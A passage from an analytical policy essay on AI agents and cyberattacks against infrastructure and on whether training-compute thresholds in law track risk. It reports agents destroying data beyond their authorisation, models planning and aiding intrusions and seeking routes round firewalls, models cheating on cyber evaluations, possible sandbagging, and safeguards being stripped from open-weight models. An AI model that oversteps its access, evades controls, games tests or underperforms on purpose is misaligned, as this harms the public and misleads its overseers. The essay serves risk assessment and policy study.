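Amazon's defence of Kiro applies to many of these accidents. A script with the wrong permissions or a tired engineer can also delete a database. If these accidents are ordinary permission errors, the use of AI does little to explain them.

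People have done more damage this way. In February 2024, an AT&T employee's misconfiguration, which no colleague had reviewed, cut off the company's US mobile network for 12 hours. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency services, according to SC Media's *AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls, says FCC*.

Aviation has had similar failures. The 2023 halt to US flights began when contract workers accidentally deleted files, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The aviation regulator traced another halt, on 13 November 2026, to a contractor's installation of a router in Arkansas, though some people suspected a new AI tool for air traffic control during the disruption. The halt affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology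 Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

These comparisons support the access hypothesis. The AT&T employee caused more harm than the agents at Replit, AWS and PocketOS because their account controlled a national network. An agent using the same account could have made the same change. Official guidance on keeping language models out of industrial control networks is based on similar reasoning.

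The objection is less convincing about probability. A script runs the commands its author wrote, so an engineer can read it and try it on a copy first. An agent composes new commands when it meets a problem, so a successful trial doesn't show what it will do after a failed login. Gizmodo notes that a person could have made the same error as Kiro, but in this case an AI agent made it. One incident can't show whether people or agents are more likely to err. But Anthropic's test shows that the likelihood varies a great deal between models with the same permissions, so a misconfigured permission can't explain the difference.

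Agents also make more changes than engineers do. Suppose an engineer makes five changes a day to live systems and one in 10,000 causes an outage. That is about one outage every 2,000 working days, or eight years. An agent that errs half as often but makes 500 changes a day causes one every 40 working days. Peer review, which AT&T had skipped and AWS later required, would help in both cases, but a colleague who can check five changes a day can't check 500 with the same care.

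*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. That is enough to show that the accidents are not isolated, but Cyera sells protection against them, and the collection doesn't include the total number of changes agents made, so it can't give a failure rate. A fair comparison would need real rates rather than invented ones, based on how many changes agents and people made to similar systems with similar permissions, and how many went wrong. Large cloud companies probably have most of this information in their change logs.

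## General-purpose models turned against industrial systems

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. The break-in was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help with the water case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by the models. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools. The GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish.

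The attacker had no known interest in OT and didn't ask Claude to look for OT systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office, recognised it as a gateway towards the plant, and recommended it as a priority target. An automated attempt to guess the password failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system.

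Dragos also found that the models used methods that were already public and brought no new industrial technique, but tools that would normally take days or weeks to develop took hours. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems and would gain from a more frightening conclusion, which makes this finding easier to believe. It also advises that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough without monitoring of the plant network. That may well be true in general, but Dragos's commercial interest is a reason for some caution, and a password was enough at Monterrey.

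Claude probably raised the chance that somebody would try to enter the plant. According to Dragos, the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. Without Claude, they might have copied the office files and left. An intruder who had worked at a utility would probably have recognised the server, as Claude did. The case contains no evidence about how much damage the attacker could have done inside.

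The domain hypothesis has the same problem here as with the GPT-4o update, because the user of an assistant chooses the domain. Claude was doing ordinary work on an office network until it found the gateway.

### Models that moved equipment in a laboratory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence and technology contractor, has tested what models can do once they get further into an industrial network. On 6 October 2026 it published preliminary results from tests in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, built to resemble a factory. The Greek outlet Infocom describes a network with separate office, intermediate and production zones. The equipment came from several manufacturers and included PLCs, operators' screens, a SCADA platform, a motor and a robotic arm.

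The company used two of the most capable models available, which it did not name. Staff told the models which parts of the network to work on and gave them general directions, but no source code or technical documents. The models needed a person's approval before exploiting any weakness or causing any physical effect.

Townsend reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) that AI agents met every objective in all eight scenarios. In one scenario, they went from a breach at the edge of the network to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found a robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

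Sixteen minutes is short compared with the time people need to notice an attack. At Saint-Noël in Quebec, the plant's operator took about half an hour to notice one. By then, an attacker as fast as Booz Allen's models would have been in the control zone for nearly a quarter of an hour. At a waterworks, a bad dose still takes hours to pass through tanks and pipes before it reaches anyone, but a robotic arm has no such delay.

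The models also recovered from mistakes. In the SCADA test, they first altered a version of the operators' display that the control room wasn't using, then worked out which version was live and altered that one. According to Infocom, the study warns that an intruder could change a process and its display together. Staff who trust their screens would then have no reason to switch to manual operation, which did much to limit the damage in Minnesota.

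The SCADA gateway already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the models had identified, so an intruder who controlled it would not have needed to break into each device separately.

Firewalls, separated networks and security software delayed or blocked some actions, and one controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one test the models could not start a motor remotely because its settings allowed only local control. When blocked elsewhere, they sometimes looked for another route. More capable models will probably find more ways round firewalls, but physical switches like those on some controllers should lose less of their effectiveness.

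The approval step let people who understood the equipment stop a dangerous command, so the study doesn't show what the models would have done by themselves or how often they would have broken something by accident.

Researchers at the security company Forescout unintentionally destroyed hardware while using Claude to help adapt an existing attack on one industrial controller to a different controller model, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The work still needed significant human guidance. An attacker who understood less than Forescout's researchers might also cause unintended damage.

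Causing deliberate physical damage usually requires knowledge of the plant as well as of computers. An attacker who wants to harm a town through its water has to know which settings matter, how the process responds and what will trip an alarm. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this know-how as the main remaining barrier. It also reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are asking public models about their OT problems, and that the knowledge accumulated there could eventually help attackers. The July 2026 attacks on US water controllers required less knowledge of the plant because locking operators out was disruptive enough.

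### Nine workable plans in ten

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos reported 16,980 tests of how ten models plan attacks on simulated industrial systems, including water treatment and power distribution. The tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

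| Models | Attempts that produced a workable plan |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If Frenos divided the complete plans evenly, each model made about 250 attempts, so luck can't explain gaps this large. But a model could score low either because it refuses to plan an attack or because it doesn't know how, and only the second reason would mean it is less capable.

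A workable plan is also far from a successful attack. Claude's proposal at Monterrey, for example, might have looked sensible on paper. Frenos gave the models information about the target, but some plans still left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos also stresses that the tests don't show models choosing targets or attacking without human direction.

The later stages matter at least as much as the plan:

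chance of physical harm = chance of a workable plan × chance of reaching the controls × chance that nothing at the plant stops the effect.

Suppose each of the last two chances is 1 in 10. A planner that succeeds 90 percent of the time then causes harm in 0.9 percent of attempts, and one that succeeds 36 percent of the time causes harm in 0.36 percent, so the better planner is 2.5 times as dangerous. An interlock that cut the last chance to 1 in 100 would reduce the harm tenfold for both. The example understates the better planner's danger if, as is probably the case, a model that plans well is also better at reaching the controls.

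### The British test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the most useful results for comparing models because it gives several of them the same task. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and the other is an industrial control system that takes seven.

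In December 2026 it added results from a harder range, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal. The table shows these results beside earlier ones.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate, 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average, never finished |
| Corporate, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average, finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
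| Industrial, 7 steps | GPT-5.5 | Never finished |
| Industrial, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished in 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished in 12 of 12 runs |

The corporate range figures come from AISI's April evaluation. The successful industrial attempts are reported in Help Net Security's May article, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports GPT-5.5's failure on the industrial range. Mathur gives the Zero Energy counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

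The industrial range most resembles a water plant, but it provides little evidence. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. GPT-5.5 could finish the 32-step corporate attack but not the 7-step industrial one, so the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate difficulty, and skill in attacking office networks doesn't necessarily carry over to industrial ones.

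Zero Energy is relevant to plants, although it contains no industrial equipment, because an attacker may have to cross the office network to reach the controls, as at Monterrey. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, runs against 100 similar networks would cost $16,800, so the price of the model is unlikely to deter many attackers.

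AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. It hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Dragos's finding that models brought nothing new at Monterrey may therefore not apply to newer ones, at least in office networks.

Models have also improved faster than AISI forecast. AISI measures progress partly by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it is unclear whether they began a new trend or made a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear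 all cyberattack*.

### Same access, different results

The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that capability matters. The older and newer models faced the same network with the same goal, and none had login credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, while the Astra models succeeded in every run that went to completion. As in Anthropic's sandbox tests, access can't fully explain the results, but here the models differed in capability rather than in how readily they exceeded their authorisation.

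Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that evaluates the security of AI models, compares two of the same models on other tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

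FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware. The newer model did much better than the older one in every category where either model solved any challenges. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels aren't very precise or that each group has few challenges.

In Irregular's tests the gap is a factor of about two to four, while in Zero Energy it is the gap between never succeeding and always succeeding. A modest advantage at each step can become a large one over a long attack. If an attack has 20 necessary steps and a model completes each with 99 percent reliability, it finishes about 82 percent of the time. At 85 percent reliability per step, it finishes about 4 percent of the time. This is only a rough estimate because real models can retry a failed step, but it shows how a new version could go from consistently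 failing to consistently succeeding without being vastly better at each step.

As with the Medicare portal, a list of the model's permissions would have understated what it could reach. GPT-6.2 Astra began a run with no account on any machine and ended it with the means to administer the company's research systems.

### From capability to training compute

The compute hypothesis also depends on a link between capability and the number of operations used in training. The tests provide much less support for that link.

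The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. More training compute is one source of such improvements. A rule based on compute also works well as a coarse filter for this kind of misuse, since it would rightly leave out dosing models.

The relation between training compute and scores is harder to establish among large models. GPT-6 Astra may have used more training compute than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could also have changed the data, the network design or the late stages of training, in which a model practises long tasks with tools. Any of these could have produced part of the gain. Booz Allen and Frenos withheld the names of their models, so outsiders can't compare the scores with estimates of training compute.

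A direct test would be to train several models by the same method with different amounts of compute, then run them on the same cyber range with identical tools and time limits and with safeguards off. Testing a second set, trained with equal compute but by different methods, would show how much the method matters. Only a developer or a well-funded government could afford to do this with models of the relevant size.

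AISI's paper also found that models performed better when they used more computing power during an attack (inference compute). The trend was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of steps, and it did not plateau in the range tested. For example, if a model averaged 10 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and 14 steps with 100 million, the trend would predict 18 steps with a billion, without further training.

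The quantities involved are tiny beside those of training. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but suppose it uses a trillion parameters for each token. With the common rule of two operations per parameter per token, a run takes

2 × 10¹² × 7.3 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

less than one 60,000th of the EU's training threshold. An attacker could multiply that budget by ten, and get a noticeably more dangerous system, without coming anywhere near a number that a law based on training compute would register.

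The same model can also do more with software that tracks its progress and lets it run and correct its own code. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an earlier index of models' attacking ability, warns that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells AI security products, but AISI also says that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the Zero Energy results.

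Safeguards can make two copies of one model differ greatly in risk. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled. The public versions have the same or nearly the same training compute and underlying capability, but they also have guardrails against cyberattacks. Safeguards are less reliable for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove them and the developer can't withdraw the copies, as AISI points out.

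The lag between closed and open models therefore matters. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Even a lag of a few months can produce a very large difference in scores, because one generation of models can go from never solving a range to always solving it. This may explain why the best open-weight model in Frenos's results produced workable plans only 36 percent of the time, and the difference may not last long. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

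OpenAI classifies its models by what they can do. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. This definition tracks the danger more closely than a count of training operations does, but a developer can apply it only after training and testing the model, and the result depends on how much effort the testers make.

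### Why the tests may mislead in both directions

The Zero Energy range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate alerts or disconnect anything. AISI had switched off some Windows defences because they didn't work well in a simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Haigh cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

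Active defence may make a large difference. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that in Booz Allen's August tests of 18 American and Chinese models, countermeasures designed for AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95 percent. A model that otherwise succeeded in 90 percent of attempts would then succeed in fewer than 5 percent. Booz Allen sells such defences, so this figure needs independent confirmation, and a 5 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

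Models can also pass a test in ways its designers didn't intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a shortcut exists only in the test, a high score overstates what the model could do to a real network.

Other features of the tests may make the models look weaker than they are, and AISI treats its results as a minimum. Its simulated company was small, tidy and newly built, whereas many real organisations have old machines, forgotten accounts and users who click on malicious links. Haigh thinks it is possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

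A model's performance on its own doesn't show how much it would help a human attacker. In a trial by RAND, an American research institute, half the participants had access to AI tools. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found that the tools' effect on completing a whole attack was generally too small to distinguish from chance, at every level of skill. This is the best evidence against an alarming reading of the other tests. But a small trial can miss a moderate effect, and the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't solve Zero Energy either.

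### The first confirmed Swiss attacks

Switzerland's federal cybersecurity office announced on 24 November 2026 that it had received its first reports of attacks made with the help of an AI agent. The victims included companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. The attackers had compromised the victim's IT systems in every case the office knew of at the time, according to Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026).

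Two days later the office counted five attacks, four of which succeeded. Three were against infrastructure operators, and the Swiss broadcaster SRF said the targets included providers of electricity, water and telecommunications, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. Two of those three succeeded. The office's director, Florian Schütz, reported no major outages, according to Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten*.

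The original success rate of 100 percent, which made headlines, was misleading. Organisations are more likely to notice and report attacks that succeed, and an agent's failed attempt can look like the automated probing that every internet-connected system receives. One additional case brought the rate down to 80 percent, and the true rate could be far lower.

The agents looked for weaknesses, chose tools, judged the results and planned their next steps. They exploited ordinary security gaps, including default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, according to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*. None of this required the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy. The office advises organisations to make fewer systems reachable from the internet and to install critical updates on the rest within 24 hours.

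Dragos had written earlier in the year that it saw no autonomous AI attacks capable of disrupting industrial systems. The Swiss cases don't contradict that assessment, because the office confirmed compromises only of IT systems, but they show that agents can compromise organisations that run essential services. As at Monterrey, the physical danger depends on what separates the office network from the plant, and on whether staff notice the intruder before it reaches the plant.

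## Training compute as a legal trigger

Two laws now place extra duties on developers whose AI models took more than a set number of operations to train. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in California.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model meets the threshold or looks likely to. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

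The compute threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The criteria for designation include test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model by the time it is released. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines catastrophic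 risks as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage.

| Line | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, EU (for models that generate language, images or video) | Documentation, compliance with copyright law | In force |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, EU | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| 10²⁶ operations, California's SB 53 | Published reports, incident reports, risk plans from large companies | In effect since January 2026 |
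| 10²⁶ operations, US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

The 10²³ training-compute threshold is a guide to which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* associates it with models that have about a billion parameters and are trained on large datasets.

The EU's July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the duties for the largest models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) called the compute threshold for those duties a relic of 2023 technology and reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had already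 pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025).

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the compute used to train the largest models keeps growing about fourfold a year, it will grow tenfold in 20 months, offsetting the increase in the threshold.

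### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

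Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below California's.

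For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use, because the computer never performs the other operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all its parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

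Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also describe a hardware-based approach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in ten weeks would take about 5,300 of these chips at full speed. Real training runs don't keep every chip fully busy, so at 40 percent of full speed the developer would need about 13,000.

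### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. One advantage is that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, because it has to plan the size of the run to book the chips. A law can then require precautions during training, such as protection against theft. Capability tests come too late to trigger those precautions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, adds that test scores depend on which test is used and how the prompts are worded. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a dangerous task, and a model's failure on a test can't prove that it lacks the ability.

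Compute is also hard to hide in principle, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against developers who try to disguise their work. In practice, the EU relies on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical check.

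A compute threshold also spares small organisations. Using 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. These estimates assume a rental price they call optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. But as computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

The most disputed advantage of training compute is its correlation with risk. Empirical scaling laws relate more training compute to lower loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these links is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

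Some invented numbers show how quickly a chain of imperfect links weakens. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and that compute affects risk only through this chain. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

The square of this is about 0.26, so compute would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk, and other factors would explain the rest.

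It is uncertain whether the risk of accidents rises or falls with training compute. Heim and Koessler note that a more capable model may be more accurate and harder to trick, which makes failures rarer, but people also rely on it more, which makes each failure worse. They found no data showing which effect is larger. The compute hypothesis is therefore better supported for misuse than for accidents like the one at PocketOS.

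Training compute is only a crude indicator of risk, so Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI's article both recommend using it only as a first filter, with closer tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a regulator can examine 50 in depth. If eight of the dangerous models are among the 50 with the most training compute, the regulator can find those eight with a twentieth of the work of examining all 1,000.

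Closer tests can clear the 42 harmless models that the filter selected, though the extra testing burdens their developers. The two dangerous models below the threshold get no further tests, so nothing later corrects the error. Calling compute a first filter is therefore a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, but a much weaker answer to the more common complaint that it misses dangerous ones.

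### A moving link between compute and risk

Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that some favour them if regulators design them well, some reject them as a poor proxy, and others accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk.

Hooker (2024) makes the best-known case for rejecting current compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. Better data and training methods let small models overtake much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

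Comparing the two models by parameter count, though, makes compute look less informative than it is. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the gap in compute is only about fivefold. The example still supports Hooker's point, since the smaller model did better with a fifth of the compute, and Meta released it only seven months after Falcon.

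According to research cited in an Institute for Law and AI article, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute would about every nine months. Over three years, this amounts to four doublings, or a factor of 16. If the trend has held since 2023, a developer could now match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from that year with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, without taking on any of the EU's systemic-risk duties.

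Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship should shift gradually and that regulators can update the threshold, a power the AI Act gives the Commission. However, efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while the proposals from France, Germany, and Erben and colleagues would raise it. Lowering it makes sense if regulators want to keep covering models as capable as the best of 2023, and raising it makes sense if they want to focus on the few that can do something new. The 2023 models have been in wide use for years, and much of what they could do wrong is already known, so focusing on the few with new capabilities seems a better use of a small regulator's time.

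Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold set at a percentile of each year's models, and add other measures to form a risk index. A percentile never goes out of date, but it selects the same share of models however dangerous they are. A threshold covering the top 5 percent of 200 models selects ten, whether all 200 are harmless or 50 are dangerous. A developer also couldn't be sure during training whether its model would be covered, because that depends on what competitors release.

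Hooker also points out that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of personal data, occur in models far below any threshold. Heim and Koessler agree and say that rules on privacy and copyright should cover general-purpose models of every size, as the AI Act's basic duties do.

### Reach and access

Bommasani and colleagues wrote the California report at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier bill with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They object that compute is a poor measure of risk because it leaves out how developers distribute a model and how widely people adopt it. A model with a thousand users and one with a billion can have the same training compute. The fault in the GPT-4o update was otherwise minor but became serious because it reached hundreds of millions of people at once.

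Regulators could count users instead of measuring training compute, as the EU already does for online platforms, which face stricter rules once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. But nobody can count a model's users before its release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know how many people run it. Heim and Koessler also argue that capability partly predicts adoption, because people use better models more and rely on them more.

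A regulator could use compute to decide who must take precautions during training, then use the number of users to decide which models need closer monitoring after release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching each threshold to the purpose of the rule and would not use training compute alone.

Counting users still misses most of what this comparison calls access reach. The PocketOS agent's token gave it the same access regardless of how many people used the same model. A developer also can't report access reach in advance, because customers decide which credentials to give an agent.

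SB 53 combines compute with the developer's revenue. Revenue is easy to check and shows who can afford the heavier duties, but it does not measure danger. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general thresholds based on company size, because small firms can build influential models.

### Capability that training compute misses

Developers can improve a model considerably after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Heim and Koessler report that such methods can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute count. If a model's main training run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tuning would bring the total to 8.08 × 10²⁴, still under the EU's threshold, but the model might then perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵.

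The AI Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, as well as for the main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out because it uses little computation and many companies fine-tune the same model. However, the 1 percent figure for fine-tuning dates from 2024, and the case for leaving out later stages weakens as developers use more computation for them.

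A regulator could instead leave a safety margin, as the Institute for Law and AI's article suggests. To catch every model that might reach the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP after a 20-fold improvement, the regulator would have to set the threshold at 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This lower threshold would cover many more models. By the time of the article, more than 200 models had passed 10²³ FLOP, compared with two in 2017.

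A bigger gap is that training-compute thresholds don't count inference compute, which helped models get further in the British cyberattack tests. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference compute could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that otherwise needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

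Extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Extra inference also adds to the cost of every answer, while training is a one-off expense. Relying on extra inference is therefore expensive for serving a billion people but practical for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Lawmakers can't easily close this gap by counting inference compute as well, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model and wouldn't be known at release.

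Distillation is a third way to get more capability from less training. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them:

teacher's answers: 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP
student's training: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP.

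Even counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, the student's total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The student could exceed the threshold only if the teacher's own training were counted too. One reply is that the teacher will usually have triggered the threshold already, so the regulator should know its capabilities, and the student normally learns only some of them. But the student may not inherit the teacher's safeguards, and its developer may be a different company with no duty to test whether they were lost.

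### Specialised models with little compute

Some specialised models are hazardous at any size. Researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. These candidates are still far from being weapons, because someone would have to make and test them. But a rule that applies only from 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute would not have triggered a review of the tool.

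The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A lower threshold for each dangerous field would catch more specialised models, but regulators would have to check what share of the training data came from that field, which is difficult. In some fields, a dangerous model may need so little compute that any useful threshold would also cover ordinary university research. Rules on who may use a tool, or buy the materials needed to act on its output, would be more practical in those fields than a compute threshold.

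### What the threshold was designed to catch

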